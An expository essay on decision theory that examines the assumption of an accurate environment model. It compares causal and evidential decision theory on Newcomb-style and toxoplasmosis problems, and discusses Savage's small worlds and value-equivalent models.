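# Assuming an accurate environment model in decision theory: separating planning problems from modelling errors

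## The assumption and the decision problems behind it

In decision theory, the accuracy assumption is that an agent's model of its environment is right in the respects that matter to the agent. The theorist gives the agent probabilities, assumes they are sound, and asks how the agent should act on them. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that contains it. They assume that its initial model "faithfully represents the environment in the ways relevant to the agent", and say they are interested in "problems that arise during planning, not problems that arise due to ...".

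A driver who has a good map but picks a bad route has a planning problem, because the fault lies in how the driver uses the map and the destination to choose turns. If the driver reasons well but the map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, the problem is a modelling error, a mismatch between the model and the environment. Once a theorist assumes that the map is accurate, any wrong turn must come from the driver's planning.

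Most authors assume an accurate model without comment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* ends its description of Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in the field, by stating that the agent "knows all these features of his decision problem". In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, first released as a technical report in 2013, Altair (2023) mentions that a real agent would need a way to infer causes from its observations, then sets the matter aside. The decision rules compared in the paper receive a finished description of the problem and return an action.

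### An agent inside its environment

The vocabulary comes from artificial intelligence. At each step an agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is what it observes next. Each percept has a utility, a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random. They also give the agent a fixed lifetime so that the sum of its utilities is finite.

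In the simplest case the agent stands outside its environment. A chess program is like this: it affects the game only through its moves, and the game holds no other information about it. For each action *a* there is then a plain distribution P_a over percepts, and the agent picks the action with the largest value of

Σₑ P_a(e) u(e),

where u(e) is the utility of percept *e* and the sum runs over all percepts. This is Savage decision theory, after the statistician Leonard Savage. Nobody has to ask where P_a comes from or what it means.

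Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the best input. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, which may also contain copies of her or people who have studied her. Much of the theory of artificial agents assumes an agent in Alexei's position. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI, Hutter's idealised design for a general learning agent, a "Cartesian dualist" because its model places it outside the environment it acts on. Leike concedes in a doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this outside view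 is often false, because real agents sit in the environment and run on parts of it. Leike still uses the outside view in the thesis and refers readers to a 2015 paper for the alternative.

Emmy's actions can change the world, and they can also be evidence of how the world already is. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a means of procrastinating and may also be evidence of bad air in the room. They call the air quality a hidden state, meaning a fact that the agent cannot see and that may influence both its actions and its percepts.

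The agent's environment model, which they write μ, is a probability distribution over hidden states and histories. With *s* for the hidden state, *a*₁ and *e*₁ for the first action and percept, and a vertical bar for "given", it breaks up as follows:

μ(s, a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = μ(s) × μ(a₁ | s) × μ(e₁ | s, a₁) × μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) × μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂) × …

The factor μ(s) is the probability of each hidden state before anything has happened. Each step then adds a percept factor and an action factor. The percept factor, such as μ(e₁ | s, a₁), is the probability of what the agent will see if the hidden state is *s* and it does *a*₁. The action factor, such as μ(a₁ | s), is the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, which a chess program working in Savage's way doesn't need. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this setup, uses "environment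 model" only for the prediction of percepts and calls the prediction of actions the "self-model". In the 2015 paper, "environment model" covers both.

Any distribution over these variables has a factorisation of this form, so the formula alone commits nobody to much. The commitment comes from a further demand, that the factors follow the order of cause and effect. The hidden state may influence every action and every percept, and each action or percept may influence everything later, but nothing runs backwards. (The authors also require the model to give every action some positive probability.)

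### Two ways to score an action

For a single decision, the model becomes P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a). It can be drawn as a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Here the arrows run from the hidden state s to the action a, from s to the percept e, and from a to e. Savage's formula requires a distribution over percepts for each action, and this graph gives two candidates.

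Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as evidence. The agent asks how likely each percept is given the news that it has taken action *a*, and picks the action with the largest value of

Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a).

Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the action as an intervention from outside. The device for this is the do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute the effect of do(*a*), imagine that someone reaches into the system and sets the action to *a* by hand. Whatever normally produces the action no longer does so, which means erasing the arrows that point into the action and striking out the factor P(a | s). Everything else stays as it was. The agent then picks the action with the largest value of

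Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s).

CDT has several formulations. This one follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his idea was to separate the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot, and to average over the factors it cannot influence.

The formulas differ only in how they weight each hidden state. EDT uses P(s | a), the state's probability once the action is known, and CDT uses P(s), its probability beforehand. Defenders of CDT argue that an action under my control should not change my opinion about things it does not cause. A defender of EDT can answer that if people in one hidden state do *a* more often than people in another, then doing *a* is informative about the state, whether or not it causes anything. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with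 Mechanised Causal Graphs*, summarise CDT as choosing the action with the best causal effect and EDT as choosing the action with the best news value.

They also spell out what each rule needs from a model, which affects what "accurate" has to mean. An EDT agent needs only correlations, which it could in principle get by watching similar agents face the same decision and recording what happened to them. A CDT agent needs to know what would happen under intervention. To find that out, somebody would have to run a trial that assigned actions to similar agents at random. The random assignment would also have to come from outside the system, so that nobody inside could have predicted it.

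### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

In the 2015 paper's version, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box, which is full or empty with equal probability. If the predictor's error rate is 0.01, an agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 when the box is full and two-boxes with probability 0.99 when it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full is then 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. An EDT agent uses these probabilities, while a CDT agent keeps the probability at 0.5 for both actions.

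| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Two-box | 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000 | 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 501,000 |

So the EDT agent one-boxes and the CDT agent two-boxes. (The paper's calculation for the one-shot problem has 500,500 in place of 501,000. This is a misprint, and the correct figure appears a page later, in a two-step version of the problem.)

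CDT prefers two-boxing by $1,000 whatever probability the agent gives to a full box, because both actions have the same expected payoff from the opaque box and two-boxing adds the contents of the transparent one. EDT's preference depends on the predictor's accuracy, but the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, EDT prefers one-boxing when the error rate is below 0.4995. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that problems with the same structure are fairly common, since employers guess how trustworthy their employees are and spouses guess at each other's faithfulness, and many of them do better than chance. Such a problem requires a hidden state that the action does not affect but does give evidence about, so that P(s | a) differs from P(s).

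Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that it is sensible to develop a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act once the boxes have been set out.

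The graph behind these figures has an arrow from the content of the box to the agent's action, but money in a closed box does not influence what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that changing the prediction would not change the decision. They add a variable, the agent's predisposition, which influences both the prediction and the choice. This correction does not change any of the four scores, provided that the box is still full half the time and the predictor is still wrong once in a hundred times, because on either graph an intervention on the action gives no information about what is in the box. A causal model can evidently be wrong about what causes what and still be adequate for this decision.

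### The toxoplasmosis problem

A second problem counts against EDT instead. Its older version is the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a world in which smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them lung cancer. The agent knows this and has to decide whether to smoke. Because readers find it hard to forget that smoking causes cancer in reality, Altair based a newer version on *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that lives mainly in cats and that some researchers suspect makes infected people fonder of cats.

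Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that chooses whether to pet a kitten. Petting it has a utility of 1, and being infected with a parasite has a utility of −10. An infected agent gets −9 if it pets the kitten and −10 if it refrains, while a healthy agent gets 1 if it pets and 0 if it refrains. Half of all agents are infected. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, but petting does not transmit the parasite. By Bayes' rule, an agent that pets is infected with probability 0.8, and an agent that refrains is infected with probability 0.2.

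| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Do not pet | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

The EDT agent leaves the kitten alone because petting it would be evidence of being ill, even though refraining would not cure the illness. The CDT agent pets it. Altair shows that, in general, an EDT agent chooses the pleasure only if the pleasure divided by the harm exceeds the difference that the action makes to the probability of the harm. Here the ratio is 1/10 and the difference is 0.6, so the condition is not met.

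Neither CDT nor EDT does well in both problems. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility it obtains, and by that standard the agent should one-box and pet the kitten. Because CDT gets the first wrong and EDT the second, they conclude that neither is the final answer for an agent inside its environment. The standard is contestable, since a committed two-boxer will not accept it for Newcomb's problem. But no one in this dispute blames the losses on the agent's beliefs, which are correct by stipulation.

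When a problem has more than one step, an EDT agent can condition on its next action alone or on its whole future policy. In a longer version of the kitten problem, the agent may first pay 4 to see a doctor, who removes any parasite. If it skips the doctor, it will meet a kitten for certain if healthy but only with probability 0.2 if infected. An EDT agent already expects that it would not pet the kitten, and the two ways of planning differ on whether this expectation counts as evidence of good health before any kitten has turned up. If the agent conditions only on its next action, skipping the doctor is worth about −4.3, so it sees the doctor, which is worth −4. If it conditions on its whole future policy, skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, so it skips. Both agents have the same model and the same utilities, so they differ only in how they plan. This choice does not arise for CDT,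 because a CDT agent treats its future actions as interventions and so learns nothing from them.

### What the word "accurate" claims

The model, the environment, and the assumption that joins them are distinct. The model μ is a belief that the agent holds. The true environment, rather than μ, generates the history of actions and percepts. The assumption is the theorist's claim, made from outside the problem, that μ is a good enough model of the true environment. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the three in their text, but their list of notation defines μ as "an accurate environment model", which makes the assumption part of the symbol's definition.

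They also don't say that the model is true. The environment contains the agent, so it might alter the agent's algorithm, and the agent's actions would then differ from the ones it planned. "In the end, model and reality will disagree," they write, and they give an example from their own setup, where the agent's policy is deterministic but its model gives every action some probability. In the kitten problem, a CDT agent is certain to pet the kitten, but its model gives that a probability of one half. Accuracy must therefore mean something weaker than truth. How much weaker depends on the phrase about the ways relevant to the agent, which the paper does not define.

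In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) states a limited version of this assumption. Sjölander complains that decision theorists seldom separate an agent's subjective model from objective reality, and cites authors who introduce an agent's credences without saying how these relate to the facts. Sjölander therefore adds a separate variable, M, for the agent's model and explicitly assumes "correct subjective models". This assumption covers only the quantities that the agent's decision theory uses. For an EDT agent, the expected utility given each action must be the same in the model as in the population the agent belongs to. For a CDT agent, the expected utility under each intervention must be the same in both. An EDT agent could wrongly believe that kittens transmit the parasite by touch and still count as having a correct model, as long as it had the correlations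 right.

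## Reasons for assuming an accurate model

The main reason for assuming an accurate model is that a bad result counts against a decision rule only if the agent's model was right. Otherwise, the agent may have reasoned well from bad information. Suppose an EDT agent believes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is wrong 1% of the time, when in fact the predictor tosses a coin. The agent takes only the opaque box and wins $500,000 on average, while an agent that takes both boxes wins $501,000 on average. The EDT agent applied its decision rule correctly and did worse because its belief about the predictor was false.

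### Losses as evidence against a rule

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) gives the fullest version of this argument. Greene treats decision theory as a kind of experimental science that works by thought experiment. The theorist varies an act or a decision theory and looks at how well the agent does. False beliefs also affect the result, so the theorist has to control for them, as a drug trial controls for differences between patients. Greene thinks demanding that a decision theory do well in spite of false beliefs would be as absurd as demanding that a flu treatment cure people who wrongly think they have flu.

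Everitt and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they judge decision rules by "whether you win". An agent's payout in Newcomb's problem depends on the environment and cannot be determined from the agent's beliefs alone. When the philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, he asked readers to imagine a being in whose predictions they have "enormous confidence". Greene points out that this confidence does not imply any particular average payout. The familiar claim that one-boxers get rich depends on the further assumption that the predictor is in fact accurate.

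In Greene's remedy, the theorist first describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the case needs, then constructs a situation in which those beliefs match the objective chances, and finally works out the average results there. For Newcomb's problem, the constructed situation contains a predictor that actually has a high chance of predicting whichever choice the agent makes.

Many decision theorists will object that what an agent ought to do depends on what it believes, whatever the world is like. On this view, the coin-tossing predictor is irrelevant, because one-boxing was either rational or irrational for the agent that believed in the predictor, and making the belief true doesn't change which. Greene calls this objection the largest obstacle to judging decision theories by their results. The three steps are meant to answer it by building the test situation from the agent's beliefs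 and adding no facts that the agent lacks. This seems a fair answer, but it makes the assumption of accuracy a way to test decision rules by their results, and theorists who reject that test have no use for the assumption.

The device also fails in some problems, such as Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will go to and is waiting there. As soon as the agent leans towards one city, it has reason to prefer the other, so its beliefs about what each act would cause keep changing and there is no fixed set of them to make true. Greene replies that a test which fails in some problems can still be used in the rest.

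An accurate model does not settle which act wins. This is a more awkward difficulty for the 2015 paper, because its two verdicts rely on different definitions of winning. Everitt and colleagues say that the winning moves are to one-box and to pet the kitten. Yet in their kitten problem, agents that pet average −7 and agents that refrain average −2. If winning means belonging to the group that ends up better off, one-boxing and refraining win, as EDT recommends. If it means doing better than the other act would have done with the hidden state unchanged, two-boxing and petting win, as CDT recommends.

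Greene's reading varies the agent's decision theory and lets the act follow from it. A reliable predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces, so agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get a million dollars, and agents whose theory recommends two-boxing tend to get a thousand. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent's decision theory has no effect on whether they have the lesion, so a theory that forbids smoking deprives its followers of the pleasure without improving their health. The same is true in the kitten case. Greene's standard also favours one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where CDT and EDT agents both two-box and tend to end up poor.

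Greene also rejects the causal decision theorists' reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so, and a problem that rewarded or punished agents for holding a particular theory would not be a fair test. The two-boxer can still hold that acts are the right thing to vary, and accept that rational agents will sometimes end up poorer. The accuracy assumption does not settle this dispute, but it ensures that the agent they are arguing about was not misinformed.

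### One model for every rule

Fixing the model also makes it possible to compare decision rules. If two agents have the same model and the same utilities but act differently, only their decision rules can explain the difference. Everitt and colleagues programmed three rules, CDT and two forms of EDT, and ran them on five problems. Action-evidential EDT conditions on the agent's next action alone, while policy-evidential EDT conditions on its whole future policy.

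| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Newcomb with precommitment | refuse contract, one-box | refuse contract, one-box | sign contract, one-box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one-box | don't look, one-box | indifferent to looking, two-box |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | see doctor, don't pet | skip doctor, don't pet | see doctor, pet |

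In the precommitment problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine exceeds the $1,000 it would gain by two-boxing, so a CDT agent that signs will one-box, and the predictor will foresee this. Signing is worth $700,000 to the CDT agent and refusing is worth $501,000, so it signs. The evidential agents expect to one-box without the contract, which is worth $990,000 to them, so they don't sign.

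In the looking problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. A CDT agent will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it is indifferent to looking. An evidential agent does better not to look, because once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them and it will take both boxes. So even with an accurate model, both action-evidential and policy-evidential agents turn down free information, though they value looking differently. Looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 to the action-evidential agent but only $11,000 to the policy-evidential agent, which, before looking, already treats its future two-boxing as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

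The evidential rules choose differently only in the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the version of the kitten problem with a doctor. Seeing the doctor has a utility of −4 under every rule. An agent that skips the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if healthy and has a 0.2 chance of meeting one if infected. An infected agent that meets no kitten falls ill straight away, with a utility of −10. As in the one-step problem, the probability of infection is 0.5, and infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, so each compares seeing the doctor with skipping the doctor and not petting.

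For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence of anything, because the model makes infected and healthy agents equally likely to skip. The agent falls ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5, and meets a kitten with probability 3/5. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, the probability that it is infected is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21,

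so this branch is worth −10/21. Skipping the doctor is then worth

2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3,

and the agent pays for the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent assumes from the start that it will skip the doctor and then answer "no" at the second step. In the model this can happen in three ways:

- The agent is infected, meets a kitten and doesn't pet it (probability 1/100).
- The agent is infected, meets no kitten and answers "no" anyway (probability 1/10).
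- The agent is healthy, meets a kitten and doesn't pet it (probability 1/5).

These add up to 31/100. Given the policy, the agent falls ill straight away with probability 10/31 and meets a kitten with probability 21/31. (The paper prints 20/31 for the first of these at one point, but uses the correct figure in the result.) Skipping the doctor is worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.5,

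which is better than −4, so this agent stays away from the doctor. A CDT agent would pet the kitten, and the same method puts skipping at −4.4 for it, so it pays.

The comparison depends partly on how the model treats an infected agent that meets no kitten. This agent has nothing left to decide, but the formal setup requires an action at every step, so the model has it answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability and no effect. When the policy-evidential agent conditions on answering "no", it discards half of the cases in which it falls ill without seeing a kitten. If this idle answer were almost certain to be "no", the 1/10 would rise to nearly 1/5. Skipping the doctor would then be worth about −210/41, or −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. It switches to seeing the doctor once the probability of an idle "no" passes about 0.62.

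The probability of each idle answer can even determine whether the policy is evidence for or against infection. If both idle answers are equally likely, the policy lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to about 0.35. If the idle answer is almost always "no", the policy raises it slightly, to about 0.51, because infected agents seldom meet a kitten and so seldom have a chance to break the policy. The other two rules give the same values in both cases. The rules differ, but whether they lead to different choices in this story depends on how likely each idle answer is, which is unrelated to parasites or kittens. An accurate model only has to be right in "the ways relevant to the agent", and that phrase therefore covers different things for different rules.

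The shared model also contains a single forecast of how the agent will behave, which the theorist gives both to a CDT agent that always pets kittens and to EDT agents that never do. The forecast cannot be right for all of them, so some theorists ask for calibrated decision problems, in which the beliefs given to an agent match what happens when that agent faces the problem.

### The ideal before the approximation

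A third argument is that theorists should know what the best decision is before they try to approximate it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) look for a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it, and returns the agent's best available action. Nobody could run such a procedure, but its purpose would be to define "best" exactly. They argue that someone who can't say what finding the best decision would be in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice.

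They are concerned with very capable AI systems, which will meet situations their designers never tested. They cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, was set to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In a simulation of the circuit board, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

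An ideal decision procedure needs a correct description of its environment. If it picks a bad action given a correct description, the fault lies in the procedure, and Soares and Fallenstein use such cases against both standard theories. Their case against EDT concerns an agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, may send it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this.

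An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Over all cases, it loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or about $100 million. An agent that always refuses receives the message only when there is a scandal, and its average loss is $0.6 million. The two agents' losses differ even though neither agent has a false belief.

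CDT does badly in a different blackmail case. The researcher has a virus that will crash the market and cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when almost sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying has the better consequences, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can foresee this and therefore blackmails the CDT agent, but would not blackmail an agent that would refuse. A CDT agent also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so both copies defect and get 1 each, though both would have got 2 by cooperating.

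More accuracy can make the standard theories harder to apply, as Soares and Fallenstein themselves show, and this is a problem for the programme. In a deterministic world, a fully accurate description gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. EDT then cannot evaluate those actions, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. A little randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent takes the best action only when cosmic rays have hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would pay to have itself reset, so EDT rates the best action as bad. CDT needs a causal graph in which the action is a single node, but an accurate description of a computer contains transistors and no such node. A graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out something important, such as the machine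 overheating during a long calculation. Someone therefore has to choose what to include in the description given to the ideal procedure.

One response is to change the framework so that it better handles an agent's model of itself. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* requires that an agent be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including propositions about itself, and that it not have to consider events it takes to be impossible. Savage's framework does poorly on these requirements. The paper instead proposes the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which the agent's own acts are propositions like any others.

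Some theorists prefer not to start from the ideal. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, observes that normative models usually assume a decision-maker who is fully rational in the Bayesian sense, and studies bounded agents whose decision trees stop short. Greene allows for both approaches. Idealised theory controls for shortages of time or computing power, while non-idealised theory treats them as part of the test conditions. A decision theory that does best with unlimited time may do worse than a cruder one when time is short. Idealisation is therefore a reason to study accurate models first, but it does not ensure that the resulting rule will suit an agent that has to learn its model from experience.

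### Savage's small worlds

The problem of selective description is older than any of these papers. In the 1950s Savage, whose formula for an agent outside its environment served as the simplest case, imagined a person who makes one decision in a lifetime by choosing a complete plan for how to live, with a response to everything that might happen. He thought nobody could make such a plan, even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead apply the theory to a manageable piece of the world, a "small world". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians ignore this restriction and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to make any choice. He says Savage called using it outside a small world "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Savage's attitude was more mixed. He used those words about planning a whole life in detail, but he still took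 the complete plan, which he called the grand decision, as the standard for judging smaller decisions.

Savage's example is a man named Jones, who has to choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping $1,000. The simplified problem, or "small world", treats these as three certain outcomes. In the full or "grand" world, each is a gamble: how much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in the family falls ill. Savage wanted to know when the simplified problem can stand in for the full one.

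For example, suppose someone offers Jones a choice of two free tickets. One wins the convertible if next summer is warm, and the other wins it if next summer is cold. Jones accurately gives each kind of summer a probability of 1/2. The car is worth 20 to him in a warm summer and 10 in a cold one. In the grand world, the warm ticket is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and the cold ticket 0.5 × 10 = 5. In a small world where "convertible" is a single consequence with its average worth of 15, both tickets are worth 7.5, and Jones sees no difference between them. To give the tickets their true values of 10 and 5 in the small world, he would have to give a warm summer a probability of 2/3 instead of the 1/2 he believes.

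Savage derived the general formula. Let P(B) be the person's real probability for an event B, and let *g* and *h* be two small-world consequences, of which *h* is better. The probability that gives the right choice between any two acts in the small world is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average amount by which *h* is better than *g* in the grand world, and E(h − g | B) is the same average given that B happens. Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if preferences within it satisfy all his postulates of rational choice. It is a true microcosm if the probabilities implied by those preferences are also the person's real ones, so that Q equals P. The utilities always carry over from the grand world, but the probabilities may not. For them to match, the advantage of one consequence over another must not depend on which small-world event occurs.

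Savage could not turn this condition into a usable test. To check it, Jones would have to work out what each prize is worth in the grand world, and he set up the small world to avoid that work. Savage felt sure that some cases were safe, such as a lottery that draws numbered tickets from a drum, where the number drawn affects a person's life only through the prizes. He could not formally explain why he felt sure. He thought the risk of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was remote, but he conceded that the lack of a criterion was a reason for caution.

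Shafer (1986) draws a stronger conclusion in *Savage Revisited*. Shafer holds that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use inside them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision at hand with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. Shafer's view fits the lottery case well, since the analogy is perfect there. But it also weakens the accuracy assumption, because a model that someone has partly made up for the occasion cannot simply match or fail to match the facts.

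The way an agent divides up the world can mislead it even when every probability is right. A student who dislikes revising might consider two states, passing the exam and failing it. In each state the student is happier without having revised, so Savage's formula, applied to these states with fixed probabilities, recommends not revising. This wrongly treats the exam result as independent of the revision. The philosopher David Lewis avoided such mistakes by having the agent average over "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies in full how everything the agent cares about depends on what it does. James Joyce objected that nobody can hold such a hypothesis in mind, so Lewis's theory does not apply to the small-world decisions people face. Joyce's own version of CDT gives the same answer however the agent divides up the world.

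*Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017) defends Lewis by making the hypotheses smaller. Each becomes a claim about causes and effects, defined using causal models with the do-operator, and an agent that is unsure what causes what can spread its probability over several of them. Stern prefers this to generalising Lewis's theory with conditional probabilities, which can let an agent's choice depend on correlations with things it cannot influence. People can think about hypotheses of this size, but they still have to decide which variables to include, and a variable they leave out may change how much the outcomes are worth, as the summer weather does for Jones.

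## Which errors in a model change the decision

Jones's simplified picture misleads him about the free tickets, but he may still be able to use it to decide correctly whether to buy the convertible or keep his $1,000. Whether a model is good enough depends on what the agent does with it. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model is faithful "in the ways relevant to the agent", which could mean several things, some much stricter than others.

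### Four standards of accuracy

Suppose a driver can get to work by a bridge or a tunnel and cares only about travel time. A model of the roads could meet any of four standards, listed from strongest to weakest.

- True in every detail: the model is right about everything, including causes the driver never observes, such as why the bridge sometimes jams.
- Same predictions: the model gives the right probability to everything the driver might observe on any route, though it may be wrong about what lies behind the observations.
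- Same values for every policy: the model gives the right expected travel time for every way of driving to work. If the bridge takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, a model on which it always takes 30 meets this standard, provided that a driver who meets a jam can no longer do anything about it.
- Same best action: the model picks the right route. If the bridge takes 30 minutes on average and the tunnel 35, a model that puts them at 25 and 50 is wrong about both and still sends the driver over the bridge.

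A model that meets one standard also meets the weaker ones, as long as the agent works out its values from the predictions in question. For a CDT agent, these must include predictions of what would happen under intervention. Meeting a weaker standard never guarantees meeting a stronger one. Everitt and colleagues give up the strongest standard when they concede that the model will differ from reality. Sjölander's version of the assumption, that the model has the right expected utility for each action, applies the value standard to a single decision.

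Machine-learning researchers usually call an environment model a world model, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that it need not capture every aspect of the environment. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define exactly how much it can leave out when the agent can see the state of its environment. Such an agent can evaluate a policy by giving every state a score and then repeatedly updating the scores. Each update replaces a state's score with the reward the agent expects at the next step plus the average (discounted) score of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of scoring functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same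 results from either model.

The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, matching the updates for four independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 200 of them free, and matching ten functions for the same policies leaves none. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model qualifies. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) adds that each policy or function the planner can do without may allow more models, including simpler ones.

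Matching every function is stricter than getting every policy's value right, because many functions are not the value of any policy. The model with the 30-minute bridge gives the correct expected travel times, but a function that scored only jams would give a different update on that model than on the real roads.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that the best predictor may be the wrong model to plan with. When a learner can choose only from a limited class of models, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent to the environment, even when another model in the class is. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that models trained for value equivalence can outperform conventionally trained models of the same capacity.

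### How much a small error can cost

A learned model will rarely get any value exactly right, so it helps to know how much harm a small error can do. Let V(a) be the value that the agent's decision rule would give to action *a* on an accurate model, and V̂(a) the value it gives on the agent's own model. Suppose that the two never differ by more than *d*. The agent picks the action â that looks best on its own model, while the best action is really a\*. Its loss is

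V(a\*) − V(â) = [V(a\*) − V̂(a\*)] + [V̂(a\*) − V̂(â)] + [V̂(â) − V(â)].

The outer brackets are at most *d* each. The middle one is zero or negative, because the agent preferred â. The loss is therefore at most 2*d*. If the best action beats every other by more than 2*d*, the agent must pick it, because any other action would lose more than 2*d*. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same argument for whole policies.

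The driver's routes differ by 5 minutes, so errors of up to 2 minutes in each route's estimated time cannot change the choice. With errors of up to 3 minutes, the model might put the bridge at 33 minutes when it takes 30, and the tunnel at 32 when it takes 35. The driver would then choose the tunnel and lose 5 minutes.

This is a worst case, in which the errors make one action look better than it is and another look worse. Errors that shift the value of every action by the same amount don't change the decision, however large they are. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem that thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.9, when the right figure is 0.5, overvalues both actions by $400,000. The true difference between the actions is only $1,000, but the agent still makes the choice it would have made with the right figure.

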